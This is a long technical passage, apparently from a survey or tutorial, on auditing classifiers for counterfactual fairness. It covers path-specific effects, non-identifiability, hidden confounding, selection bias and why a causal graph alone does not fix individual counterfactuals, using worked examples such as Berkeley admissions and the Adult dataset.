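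Fair K is now used beyond the original illustration, and *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as widely adopted. Most of the literature assumes that A shares no causes with the other features, and Fair Add shows how much this assumption can matter. If the college applied Fair Add's method to Nadia's score, it would subtract her group's average of 60 and keep the remaining 2 points. Her counterfactual score would be 2 points above the other group's average, or 72. Subtracting group averages thus attributes the entire gap to A, even if region explains all of it. In the law school data, a hidden common cause of race and exam scores would produce the same error.

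### Permitted effects

So far, every effect of A on the decision has counted as unfair. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give an example in which that seems too strict. A construction firm hires workers partly on a strength test. Sex affects the results, but Nabi and Shpitser consider this effect acceptable because the work demands strength. Sex also affects how many children an applicant has or the part children play in her career, and they hold that the firm must not penalise women for having children. They propose to define discrimination as an effect of A along disallowed paths in the graph. Which paths are disallowed depends on the case, since the same strength test would be hard to defend when hiring an accountant.

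Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this into a criterion for individuals. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Let Π be the set of unfair paths, and write Ŷ_Π(a', U) for the decision when the change to a' passes along the paths in Π while every other path carries the actual value a. The requirement is

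P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_Π(a', U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y and a'. To compute the right side, the auditor works through the graph from causes to effects and gives each variable the value that its incoming paths dictate, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) sets out. If Π contains every path from A to the decision, the criterion is ordinary counterfactual fairness.

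Nabi and Shpitser's own condition is weaker, because it only keeps the average effect of A along the unfair paths within chosen limits.

Suppose an employer's classifier computes an index by adding the test score to twice the years of experience, and the employer hires anyone whose index is at least 70. Maria has a score of 60 and 3 years of experience, so her index is 66 and she doesn't get the job. According to the auditor's model, if she had been a man, she would have scored 3 points higher on the test and had 1 more year of experience. Her index would then have been 63 + 2 × 4 = 71, and she would have been hired.

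Suppose the auditor accepts the employer's argument that the job requires experience, and therefore permits the effect of sex on experience. Maria's years stay at 3 and only her score changes, so the index is 63 + 6 = 69 and the decision no longer switches. It also doesn't switch if only her experience changes, since the index is then 60 + 8 = 68. Neither effect is enough by itself, so the audit can't attribute the switch in the full test to either one alone.

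Permitting the effect of sex on experience may also permit a path that Nabi and Shpitser disallow, the one that runs through children. If Maria lost her year of work because she had a child, her sex affected her experience through that path. An auditor who draws a single arrow from sex to experience will not notice the conflict.

### Permission belongs to paths

Suppose each year of experience also raises test scores by one point. Of the 3 points Maria would gain as a man, 1 then comes from the extra year of experience and 2 come from other effects of sex. Experience now affects the index both directly and through the score, so "permit experience" no longer fully specifies which effects to permit.

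| Paths that count as unfair | Score | Years | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paths | 63 | 4 | 71 |
| Sex to score, without passing through experience | 62 | 3 | 68 |
| All paths through experience | 61 | 4 | 69 |
| All paths that reach the index through the score | 63 | 3 | 69 |

The decision changes only under the first choice if the pass mark is 70, but under every choice except the second if it is 69.

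The third row has the same structure as a linear example that Chiappa and Gillam use to explain their method. They subtract the unfair effect from the mediator and that effect's consequences from any later feature, leaving the rest of the person's record unchanged. Nabi and Shpitser instead average over the possible values of the affected features, which discards individual information, as replacing Bob with the average immigrant would.

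The difference affects accuracy. Both pairs of researchers used census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and both wanted to remove the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. Chiappa and Gillam report that the averaging method reduced accuracy from 82 to 72 per cent, while their own method stayed between 79 and 82 per cent for most of its training. They also pushed the estimated background variables to be independent of sex, because effects that the equations miss can end up in those variables. After 20,000 training steps, accuracy had fallen to 74 per cent, no better than a dummy classifier.

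Whether an effect is permitted can also depend on the protected attribute. *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (2020) lets the user accept a mediator as a legitimate basis for decisions with respect to one attribute but not another. For example, an auditor might permit the effect of sex on the strength test but forbid the effect of race.

In many applications, the auditor permits every mediated path and treats only the direct arrow from A to the decision as unfair, a choice that *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) describes as typical. For a trained classifier, this choice reduces the test to the flip test, which the insurer passed even though it charged by car colour.

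### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Path-specific effects also help to explain a gap between groups. Zhang and Bareinboim divide such a gap into a direct effect, which A has on the decision without any mediator, an indirect effect, which passes through mediators, and a spurious effect, which comes from confounders. Let M(a₁) be the value that the mediators would have if A were a₁, and let Ŷ(a₀, M(a₁)) be the decision if A were a₀ but the mediators had that value. For people with A = a₁, compared with people with A = a₀:

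- The spurious effect is P(Ŷ(a₀) = 1 | a₁) − P(Ŷ = 1 | a₀).
- The indirect effect is P(Ŷ(a₀, M(a₁)) = 1 | a₁) − P(Ŷ(a₀) = 1 | a₁).
- The direct effect is P(Ŷ = 1 | a₁) − P(Ŷ(a₀, M(a₁)) = 1 | a₁).

When we add the three lines, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the observed gap, P(Ŷ = 1 | a₁) − P(Ŷ = 1 | a₀). The spurious line gives both groups the same value of A, so any remaining difference must come from causes in which the groups already differed. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that spurious effects lie causally before A and the others come after it. The same subtraction works for average scores. In the college example with c = 3, the spurious part of the ten-point gap is 7 points.

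Zhang and Bareinboim use a hypothetical lawsuit over religious discrimination to show why the distinction matters. A company hires everyone with a high level of education and nobody else. In this society, education makes people less religious, and believers tend to live near religious institutions. Believers and non-believers have very different hiring rates, and a rejected applicant sues. An expert witness calculates the usual causal measures and finds that religion has no effect on hiring. The measures are correct, because changing applicants' beliefs would change neither their education nor the decision. The whole gap is spurious and arises because education affects both belief and hiring.

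The company passes the test of counterfactual fairness. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that causal definitions permit any disparity that comes from a shared cause, because such a disparity isn't an effect of the attribute. Whether society should permit it is a separate question. Zhang and Bareinboim treat spurious effects as a possible form of discrimination and give the example of redlining, in which a bank avoids districts whose residents mostly belong to one racial group. An auditor who shares that concern should report the spurious part of the gap as well as the switch rate.

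*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes a rule for all three effects. The user decides whether business necessity justifies each one. If it doesn't, the effect should be zero, and if it does, the effect on the predictions should equal the effect on the true outcome. An employer who is allowed to use experience would still break the rule by giving it more weight than job performance warrants. To apply the rule, the auditor needs data on the true outcome, which the basic test doesn't require.

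### When a path's effect cannot be identified

An effect is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Path-specific effects are often not identifiable, even when the graph is correct.

In the last row of Maria's table, for example, the path from sex through experience to the score is counted as unfair, but the path from experience straight to the index is permitted. Her experience must therefore be 4 years in the equation for the score and 3 years in the index. To estimate how common such combinations are, a researcher would need to know how much experience the same people would have both as women and as men. No dataset contains both values, and even an experiment that could assign sex would give only one per participant. The row has a figure only because the example supplies exact equations.

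Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that this pattern holds generally when there are no hidden common causes. The effect is unidentifiable exactly when A influences some variable along a path that counts, and that variable influences the outcome along one path that counts and another that doesn't. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness, because it has to behave both as if A had changed and as if A had not. In one of the paper's examples, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Researchers can't estimate how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never received AZT, because pneumonia also affects survival directly. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only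 through painkiller use.

Hidden common causes can also make an effect unidentifiable. Suppose experience does not affect test scores, but unrecorded ambition improves both. The effect along the path through the score alone combines the scores that women would have as men with the experience that they have as women. How often high scores would then occur together with long experience depends on ambition, and it cannot be determined from the data. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) derives the same result for two mediators with a hidden common cause. Chiappa and Gillam restate a graphical test, under which the effect is unidentifiable if hidden common causes link the first variable on an unfair path to the first variable on a permitted one.

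Nabi and Shpitser suggest several remedies. The most direct is to measure the hidden cause or a good proxy for it. Otherwise, the researcher can look for a larger set of paths that includes the unfair ones and has an identifiable effect. This effect is an upper limit on the unfair one if all the paths push in the same direction. In Maria's case they do, so if the full test had left her decision unchanged, no choice of unfair paths could have switched it. But the full test does switch it, so we still don't know whether the unfair paths alone would. A last resort is to calculate the range of values that the data allow, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does for counterfactual quantities in general.

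Nabi and Shpitser reject a fourth option, proposed by other researchers, of deleting arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable. They call this "redefining success". If the auditor believed the original graph, a result from the altered one describes a different causal system from the one the auditor set out to test.

### Berkeley again

The 1973 Berkeley graduate admissions data, which cover 12,763 applications to 101 departments, have been the standard example of a permitted path since the first papers on causal fairness. The gap in admission rates between men and women disappears within departments. Ordinary counterfactual fairness counts the effect of sex through choice of department as unfair. Kusner and colleagues permit this effect in their supplement because, they argue, applicants choose their department freely. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would dispute that the choice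 is separate from what sex means.

Even with that path permitted, the data may not settle whether sex directly affected admissions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) compares the evidence on a direct effect with and without a hidden common cause of department and admission.

Without one, the test is simply whether men and women who apply to the same department have the same chance of admission, as they should if sex has no direct effect. The original study in 1975 found too little evidence to reject equal chances, and concluded that the committees had not discriminated. The test has to examine each department separately, because the average direct effect could be zero even if one department favoured men and another favoured women.

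The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that something unrecorded might affect both the choice of department and the decision. Technical skill is a plausible example. Suppose only highly skilled women apply to a physics department, while men of all skill levels apply. Equal admission rates would then mean that the department held women to a higher standard, and the comparison within departments would hide this bias.

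Bhadane and colleagues therefore use a test that allows for such a cause. If sex has no direct effect, then for every department d,

max P(D = d, admitted | A) + max P(D = d, rejected | A) ≤ 1,

where D is the department and each maximum is over the two sexes. To see why, suppose 70 per cent of men apply to physics and get in, while 60 per cent of women apply to physics and don't. If sex made no direct difference, every applicant would be either someone whom physics would admit or someone whom it would reject. At least 70 per cent would have to be of the first kind and at least 60 per cent of the second, which is impossible if the two sexes have the same mix of hidden traits.

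They applied the test to the six largest departments and found no violation in a million draws from the distribution of admission patterns that the data support. They call fairness "undecidable" because some models with a direct effect fit the data and so do some without one. The test is also easy to pass, because a violation can occur only if the share of men and the share of women who apply to the same department add up to more than 1. If every department attracts less than half of the men and less than half of the women, no pattern of decisions, however biased, can violate the inequality.

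An auditor who can run a trained admissions classifier avoids this problem. If changing only the sex recorded on an application changes the output, sex has a direct effect on the output, whatever hidden causes influenced the applicants' choices.

Chiappa and Gillam used Berkeley data to show that a model can remove an unfair direct effect of sex with little loss of accuracy. They altered the records of 4,526 applicants to discriminate against women, so they knew which effect was unfair. A predictor that used both sex and department was right 71.6 per cent of the time, and one that used only department was right 67.9 per cent of the time. Their method, which removed the direct effect and kept the effect through department, was right 67.1 per cent of the time, less than a point below the best a fair predictor could achieve.

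### Mediators that nobody recorded

An auditor can permit or forbid only paths through variables that appear in the graph. When a mediator is missing, its path merges with whatever other path connects the same variables. In their analysis of records of American defendants, for example, Nabi and Shpitser permitted the effect of race on reoffending through prior convictions and treated the rest as discrimination. They estimated that being Black instead of white multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the remaining path. That figure includes the effects of poverty, policing and anything else missing from the graph. Another auditor might have wanted to treat some of these effects separately.

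The same problem can arise within a single arrow. Suppose religion does cause the whole ten-point gap in the college example, partly because members of Nadia's group receive less coaching and partly because examiners mark them down. An auditor who permits the effect of coaching needs to know how many points come from the marking. If at least three do, the decision about Nadia changes. Without a record of coaching, the auditor can't tell from the test scores how the ten points divide.

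Leaving out a mediator can make counterfactual scores wrong even if the auditor permits none of the attribute's effects. Suppose all ten points come from coaching. Each hour adds one point, and members of the lower-scoring group receive half the hours they would have received in the other group. They average 10 hours, so they would have averaged 20. Nadia and Samir both scored 62, but she had 10 hours of coaching and he had 2. In the other group, Nadia would have had 20 hours and scored 72, while Samir would have had 4 and scored 64. The college would have admitted her and still rejected him. But an auditor who has only the scores will probably add ten points to both, giving each a counterfactual score of 72.

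More refined adjustments of the score have the same weakness. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023) gives each woman the value found at the same rank among men, so a woman at the 40th percentile of women receives the value at the 40th percentile of men. The method adjusts both outcomes and mediators this way, but it can't adjust a mediator that nobody recorded. If an auditor applied it to the scores alone, Nadia and Samir would again receive the same result, because they have the same rank.

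*Rank-Preserving Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Mediators* (Boustani and Bothmann, 2026) addresses this problem for rankings in admissions, lending and hiring. It shows that methods which adjust the outcome and bypass the mediator can close the gap between groups but still get individuals' counterfactuals wrong, and so may rank people unfairly. The paper's alternative, Causal Mediator Flows, estimates the missing mediator from proxies, which for coaching might be records of fees or attendance. The method uses a normalising flow, a neural network with reversible steps, to turn a person's data into background variables and then turn those into counterfactual data. It changes the estimated mediator first, then carries the change along the arrow to the outcome. With good proxies, it could distinguish Nadia from Samir.

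Preliminary simulations and a law school ranking study suggest that the method reconstructs individual counterfactuals better than methods that leave out the mediator. Simulations can test this directly because the researcher knows each person's true mediator. Real admissions records contain only the proxies, and two models that fit those proxies equally well may give different estimates of how many hours of coaching Samir would have had.

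## Hidden common causes and selection into the data

Coaching, which separated Nadia from Samir, lies on a path from religion to the test score. An unrecorded variable can also be a common cause of two variables in the graph. The usual way of computing a counterfactual input assumes no such causes, so that the background variables are independent of one another and of the protected attribute, A. If that assumption is wrong, the auditor will infer the wrong background variables and may compute the wrong x'. The way people get into a dataset can cause the same kind of error, even if the auditor has recorded every common cause.

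### Where the hidden cause sits

Take a law school model in which A affects college grades, G, and exam scores, L, and grades also affect exam scores:

G = αA + U_G and L = βA + δG + U_L.

The auditor estimates the coefficients by regression and treats what is left over, the residuals, as the background variables.

Suppose first that motivation, which nobody recorded, raises both grades and exam scores but has nothing to do with A. People with a high U_G then tend to have a high U_L. Let kU_G be the average of U_L among people with a given U_G. The regression can't separate the effect of grades from the effect of motivation, so it finds

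L = (β − kα)A + (δ + k)G + (U_L − kU_G).

The regression estimates both coefficients incorrectly, and the inferred background variable is U_L − kU_G instead of U_L. But the fitted equations give the correct change in L when A changes from 0 to 1, because (β − kα) + (δ + k)α = β + δα. For example, if α = 2, β = 3, δ = 1 and k = 0.5, the regression estimates the coefficients of A and G as 2 and 1.5 instead of 3 and 1, but the exam score changes by 5 points with either pair, since 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 3 + 1 × 2.

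The errors no longer cancel if the auditor permits the effect that passes through grades and therefore keeps G fixed. The exam score should then change by 3 points, but the fitted equation gives a change of 2. The errors also don't cancel if the graph has no arrow from A to L, even if A has no direct effect on L, because the regression then has no A term to absorb the error.

A hidden cause shared by A and a feature is a more serious problem. Let X = αA + U, and suppose U is on average b higher among people with A = 1 than among those with A = 0. The regression then estimates the effect of A as α + b and the background variable as U − bA, up to a constant. The counterfactual input is therefore wrong by b, and the error does not cancel. In the college example, α was 3 points and region made b equal to 7.

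An auditor can't detect this by checking whether the residuals are still associated with A, because regression makes them average zero in both groups whatever the value of b. A predictor that uses these residuals as inputs isn't counterfactually fair. If A changed from 0 to 1, X would change by α, but the predictor would subtract α + b, so its input would fall by b.

### A budget for hidden correlation

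If the auditor sets no limit on the strength of a hidden cause, they may learn very little from the data. In the Berkeley case, Bhadane and colleagues allow any common cause of department and admission. They prove that a valid test of whether sex directly affected admissions is then also a valid test of their inequality, and vice versa. The admissions data satisfy the inequality, so they contain no further evidence about whether sex had a direct effect.

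In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher assumes a hidden cause of a given strength, re-estimates the effect, and repeats this with stronger causes until the effect disappears. An expert then judges whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. The idea goes back at least to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, adapted this to counterfactual fairness. They compare two causal models. Model A is the modeller's guess, in which the error terms of the features are independent. Model B has the same arrows, but its error terms are correlated, as they would be if the features had a hidden common cause. Kilbertus and colleagues treat Model B as the truth and measure how unfair a predictor built with Model A would then be. For the law school records,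 the procedure has five steps:

1. Fit Model A, compute each student's residuals, and train a predictor of first-year grades that uses only those residuals. This predictor is counterfactually fair if Model A is correct.
2. Fit Model B with a chosen correlation, p, between the error terms for college grades and exam scores.
3. Use Model B to compute the grades and scores that each student would have had if their race had been different.
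4. Convert these counterfactual grades and scores into residuals with Model A's equations, as an unsuspecting modeller would, and give them to the predictor.
5. Square the difference between the two predictions for each student and take the average.

The result is their measure of counterfactual unfairness,

CFU = (1/n) Σ (f(ûᵢ) − f(ûᵢ′))²,

where f is the predictor, and ûᵢ and ûᵢ′ are the residuals from student i's actual and counterfactual records. The modeller sets a budget, p_max, for the largest correlation to allow, and looks for the highest CFU within it. It is also possible to work backwards by choosing an unacceptable CFU, finding the smallest correlation that produces it, and asking experts whether so much hidden confounding is likely.

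With two features, the worst case within the budget occurs at p_max. With more features, the modeller has to search, because some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, if one error term is equally correlated with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, its correlation with each can't exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use gradient ascent, which adjusts all the correlations in small steps that increase the CFU.

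In the law school data, CFU rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones. The second experiment used the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, their manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. It allowed the error terms of all three satisfaction scores to be correlated. CFU followed a similar pattern, rising early, levelling off and rising slightly at the end.

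It is hard to know how much of this unfairness hidden causes would produce. The law school graph has arrows from race to both features and from grades to exam scores. This is the case above in which the errors cancelled, so an exactly fitted linear model would have a CFU of zero at every p. The positive values must come from some departure from that case, perhaps including the fitting procedure's penalty on large coefficients. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misspecification of the model caused the early rise and that numerical instability caused the rise above 0.9.

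Kilbertus and colleagues also compared the fair predictor with two ordinary ones, one using every feature and the other using everything except race. Both had higher unfairness scores than the fair predictor did at any correlation tested. These scores are the average squared distance between the ordinary predictor's output and the fair predictor's output on the real records, without changing anyone's race. A predictor that always gave the fair predictor's output plus 0.3 would be exactly as counterfactually fair, but its unfairness score would be 0.09 even if Model A were correct. The comparison is therefore only indirect evidence that a fair predictor stays fairer than an ordinary one when there are hidden causes.

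An auditor can measure an existing classifier more directly by computing x' under Model B for a range of correlations and giving each version to the classifier. This produces a range of switch rates, which still depends on the arrows. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021), a doctoral thesis that presents the same method, points out that the analysis assumes all the arrows between recorded variables are correct.

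### Hidden causes of the attribute itself

The method handles correlations among the features' error terms, but not between those terms and A. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) handle the second kind in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*. They start from Zhang and Bareinboim's template of confounders and mediators, and let A share hidden causes with the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. In their example of prison sentences, a defendant's family background might be related to both race and criminal history. They also drop the assumption that each variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term.

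A number Γ, which is at least 1, limits the strength of the hidden cause. When the attribute A has two values, Γ is the largest factor by which knowing the hidden cause could change the odds that a person has the attribute, given the recorded confounders. If Γ = 1, knowing the hidden cause doesn't change those odds. Suppose half of the people with certain recorded characteristics belong to a group, so the odds are 1 to 1. If Γ = 2, the odds among those who also share a value of the hidden cause must lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so between a third and two thirds of them belong to the group.

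For each Γ, Schröder and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest direct, indirect and spurious effects consistent with the data. They break each effect into parts that the data determine and parts that they don't, then limit the undetermined parts. They can then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping even the worst-case effects below a threshold the user chooses. Since the network's output is a known function of its inputs, they only need limits on how A affects the mediators. The same is true for an auditor who can run a trained classifier.

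In simulations, where the true effects are known, the calculated ranges contained them as long as Γ was large enough. In one simulation, averaged over five runs, the direct effect of the attribute on an ordinary network's predictions lay between 0.06 and 0.14. Training a network to be fair on the assumption of no hidden causes reduced this to between 0.05 and 0.06, and the new method reduced it to between 0.00 and 0.01. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because it trains the network to shrink the same worst-case figures that the researchers report. The researchers also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a survey of American prisoners. An ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while their network predicted similar lengths. The true effects in those data are unknown, so the example can't confirm that the fairer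 predictions are correct.

The method is limited as a test of counterfactual fairness because it bounds average effects within groups, which can be zero even if individual decisions depend on A. It also assumes that no two mediators share a hidden cause and that no mediator shares one with the outcome. Kilbertus and colleagues study the case where two mediators share a hidden cause, so an auditor who suspects both kinds of hidden cause can't rely on either method alone.

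Schröder and colleagues suggest two ways to choose Γ. Sometimes experts can say that a hidden cause is unlikely to be stronger than some recorded variable, or than a multiple of it. If not, the auditor can increase Γ until the range of possible effects includes zero, and report that value of Γ. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) similarly tests a ruling of non-compliance against hidden confounding at strengths from 0 to 1.5. The compliance threshold is 0.05, and even at a strength of 1.5 the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.21, so the ruling stands throughout the range. Readers can still dispute the assumption that the confounding is no stronger than 1.5.

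### Treating sex like a coin toss

Fawkes and colleagues worked out what a fairness model implies if, like most, it rules out hidden causes of A altogether. Let X(a) be the features that a person would have if the attribute were a. Suppose that the background variables are independent of one another, and that the set of protected attributes satisfies ancestral closure, so that A shares no causes with the features. Then

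X(a) is independent of A, for every a.

X(a) is independent of A, a property statisticians call ignorability. This holds because the model computes X(a) from a and the background variables behind the features, and those variables are independent of A.

Ignorability lets a researcher use one group to learn what would have happened to the other. In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets a drug, so the patients who got it show how the untreated patients would have done, on average, with treatment. In the law school data, the same assumption means that if the men who applied had been born female, all of them would still have gone to college and taken the entrance exam, and their marks as a group would have been indistinguishable from those of the women who applied.

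Fawkes and colleagues accept something close to ignorability for birth sex in a whole population, because sex at birth is nearly random. They don't accept it for race, because a child's race is correlated with the family's education and wealth and with the neighbourhood of birth. Even for sex, the assumption may fail in a dataset that covers only part of the population.

### A gap that selection creates

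Suppose two equally large groups take a test, and scores in both are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Group membership, A, has no effect on anyone's score. A company has records only of its applicants. Members of the first group apply if they score at least 50, but members of the second expect worse treatment and apply only if they score at least 60. The average score in the company's data is 75 for the first group and 80 for the second.

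An auditor who draws an arrow from A to the score and fits an additive model will conclude that belonging to the second group adds 5 points. Suppose the company's classifier ignores A and accepts anyone who scores at least 70. Tom, in the first group, scores 67 and is refused. The auditor calculates his counterfactual score as 72, which the classifier would accept, and reports a violation. But Tom would have scored 67 and been refused in either group, so the decision was counterfactually fair.

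The additive model doesn't fit the data perfectly, because scores span 50 points in the first group and 40 in the second. An auditor who notices this might use a more flexible equation that matches people by their rank within each group. That equation fits the data exactly but gives worse results.

| Auditor's model | Tom's counterfactual score | Switch rate, first group | Switch rate, second group |
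|---|---|---|---|
| A has no effect (correct) | 67 | 0% | 0% |
| A adds 5 points | 72 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Same rank in the other group | 73.6 | 15% | 15% |

The association arises because both A and the score affect who applies. If an applicant belongs to the second group, we know that they scored at least 60. A and the score have no common cause, so the company cannot explain the gap by recording one.

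Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose belonging to the second group lowers everyone's score by 10 points, so its scores reach only 90, while the application thresholds stay at 50 and 60. Applicants from each group then average 75. An auditor who sees no gap may conclude that A has no effect and miss every decision that changes because of the lost 10 points.

If the auditor knows the thresholds, it helps to compare only people who score at least 60. In the original example, both groups then average 80 and the false effect disappears. In the second example, the averages are 80 and 75, so the auditor detects the effect but estimates it at half its true size.

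### A condition on selection, and a bound

Let S = 1 for people in the dataset and S = 0 for everyone else, and let S(a) be the value of S that a person would have if the attribute were a. Fawkes and colleagues assume that ignorability holds in the whole population. They prove that a model with independent background variables and ancestral closure can then give the right counterfactuals for the people in the dataset only if ignorability also holds among those people. This in turn requires

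P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a') = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a').

The left side compares a person's chance of getting into the data with the average chance in that person's group. The right side makes the same comparison for the same person with the other value of A. If a certain woman is twice as likely to apply to law school as women are on average, then she would also have to be twice as likely to apply as men are on average if she had been born male.

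There are three ways to defend this condition. The dataset may include the whole population, as a census does. It may be a random sample, so that neither A nor the features affect who is in it. Or the effects of A and the features on selection may happen to balance exactly. Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect such a balance in the law school data, where students with better grades and exam scores are more likely to apply.

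The condition also leads to a test. The probability at the top of the right side can't be more than 1, so for every x that occurs in group a,

P(S = 1 | X = x, A = a) ≤ P(S = 1 | A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a').

By Bayes' rule, the limit on the right equals

P(A = a | S = 1) P(A = a') / (P(A = a' | S = 1) P(A = a)),

which requires only the shares of the two groups in the dataset and in the population. In the test-score example, 40 per cent of the second group and 50 per cent of the first are in the data, so the limit for the second group is 0.8. But everyone in that group who scores at least 60 is certain to be in the data. Since 1 is more than 0.8, no model of this kind can give the right counterfactuals.

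Fawkes and colleagues apply the test to Adult, a popular dataset of 48,842 people from American census records. Women make up 33 per cent of the dataset but were 50.9 per cent of the population in 1994. The limit for women is therefore (0.33 × 0.491) / (0.67 × 0.509), or about 0.48. The dataset includes everyone in the census database who met certain criteria, such as working more than zero hours. A woman who met the criteria therefore had a selection probability of 1, more than twice the limit. To satisfy the condition, her probability of selection as a man would have had to be about 2.1, which is impossible.

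This probability of 1 applies to people in the census database, not all Americans, so the argument holds only if the database was representative of the population. Nabi and Shpitser used Adult to estimate the effects of sex along particular paths, as did Chiappa and Gillam. If the database was representative, the assumptions that usually guarantee that such effects are identifiable fail in Adult.

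The test is inconclusive for two other datasets. The limit for women is about 0.42 in a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants and about 0.79 in the law school data, based on the group shares that Fawkes and colleagues give. To find a violation, the auditor would need to identify a subgroup of women whose chance of being in the data is above the limit. Failing to find one isn't evidence that the model is right, because the condition can fail without the limit being exceeded. The auditor would still have to defend the condition in one of the three ways above.

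### Can the counterfactuals mean something else?

Fawkes and colleagues consider two narrower questions that a model fitted to selected data might still answer. The first is what people would have been like if their sex had been different, among those who would have been in the data either way. But nobody knows who those people are. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients in a trial die of other causes, because they can't tell which patients would have survived both with and without the treatment. The second question is what an applicant would have been like if their sex had changed at the moment they applied. Their grades and exam scores would already be fixed, so the right comparison would be the flip test, and the model's adjustments to grades would be a mistake.

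They also argue that the usual models can treat people unfairly. Suppose A is a severe disability that halves the time a student can work. Anyone who gets good enough marks to apply to law school in spite of it is probably exceptional, and would have done far better without it. But if disabled and non-disabled applicants have similar marks, a model that assumes ignorability will predict that an average disabled applicant would have been an average applicant without the disability.

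Silva agrees that selection is extremely important but disputes this example. Suppose the disability never improves anyone's marks, and a predictor gives positive weight both to the marks a person would get with the disability and to the marks they would get without it. If two applicants have the same actual marks and only one has the disability, that applicant would have done at least as well without it, and the other would have done no better with it. The predictor therefore ranks the disabled applicant at least as high, even though it is counterfactually fair.

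The argument is correct, but "at least as high" includes a tie. A model fitted to applicants whose average marks are equal may estimate that the disability has no effect, and the two applicants will then get the same prediction. Silva's reply therefore defends the definition of counterfactual fairness, which can give credit for overcoming a disadvantage if the model correctly specifies its size, but the reply doesn't solve the problem of estimating that size from selected data. Silva also denies that counterfactual fairness requires ancestral closure. But without closure, A may share causes with the features, and then ignorability can fail even in the whole population.

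### What an audit should declare about selection

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, found selection bias in 85 per cent of 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods. They recommend that an analyst first state the reference population, the people to whom the fairness claim is meant to apply. It should include at least everyone on whom the classifier will be used, and sometimes more people. For example, if a firm's reputation keeps most women from applying, the firm may look fair for that reason when only its applicants are compared.

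The analyst then adds S to the causal graph, with arrows from whatever affects who gets into the data. These causes usually include A and some of the features, and may include the true outcome, as when a bank has repayment records only for people it lent money to. The third item is a sensitivity parameter, here P(S = 0), the share of the reference population missing from the data. For each value of this share, a computer program searches all the causal models that fit the data and finds the lowest and highest values of a fairness measure, such as the switch rate in the reference population, P(Ŷ(A = 1) ≠ Ŷ(A = 0)).

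These ranges can be very wide. In one analysis of Adult, the researchers allowed up to 5 per cent of the recorded outcomes to be wrong and up to 5 per cent of the population to be missing. The largest possible gap in error rates between the groups was then the maximum the measure can take. Their method uses only the attribute, the true outcome and the decision, so an auditor who also has the features and can run the classifier may be able to narrow the range. Assumptions about how people enter the data also narrow it, but unrealistic ones make the result look more certain than it is. The researchers therefore advise starting with as few assumptions as possible before adding more.

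For an individual test, the auditor also needs a range for the shift in each feature that A affects. In the test-score example, the auditor should name everyone who takes the test as the reference population, draw arrows from A and the score to S, and report that 50 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second are missing. If the application thresholds are unknown, the auditor can't tell how much of the 5-point gap A caused. By giving a range of 0 to 5 points for that effect, the auditor would be assuming that selection may have exaggerated it but can't have hidden or reversed it. If selection could have added up to 10 points to the gap, the effect could be from −5 to 5 points. The switch rate in the first group then lies between 0 and 10 per cent, and the auditor can't say whether the affected applicants would have gained or lost by belonging to the other group.

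## Why the graph alone does not fix the counterfactual

Even if the causal graph is correct, no two variables share a hidden cause, and the data cover the whole reference population, the auditor may be unable to tell whose decision would change, or even how many decisions would. The graph specifies which variables affect which, and the data show how often each value occurs in each group. Neither shows what value a person in one group would have had in the other.

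### One graph, two switch rates

A lender's classifier approves applicants who have a permanent job and refuses everyone else. Let A be nationality, 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and let X be 1 for people with a permanent job. The graph is a single arrow from A to X. Forty per cent of immigrants and 60 per cent of locals have a permanent job.

Let the background variable U be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and suppose immigrants have a permanent job if U is at most 0.4. If locals have one when U is at most 0.6, changing someone's nationality changes whether they have a permanent job only if their U lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the switch rate is 20 per cent. If locals instead have one when U is above 0.4, changing nationality changes this for everyone, so the switch rate is 100 per cent.

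Both equations fit the graph and the data exactly. Even a perfect experiment that assigned nationality at birth by coin toss would produce the same 40 and 60 per cent under either equation.

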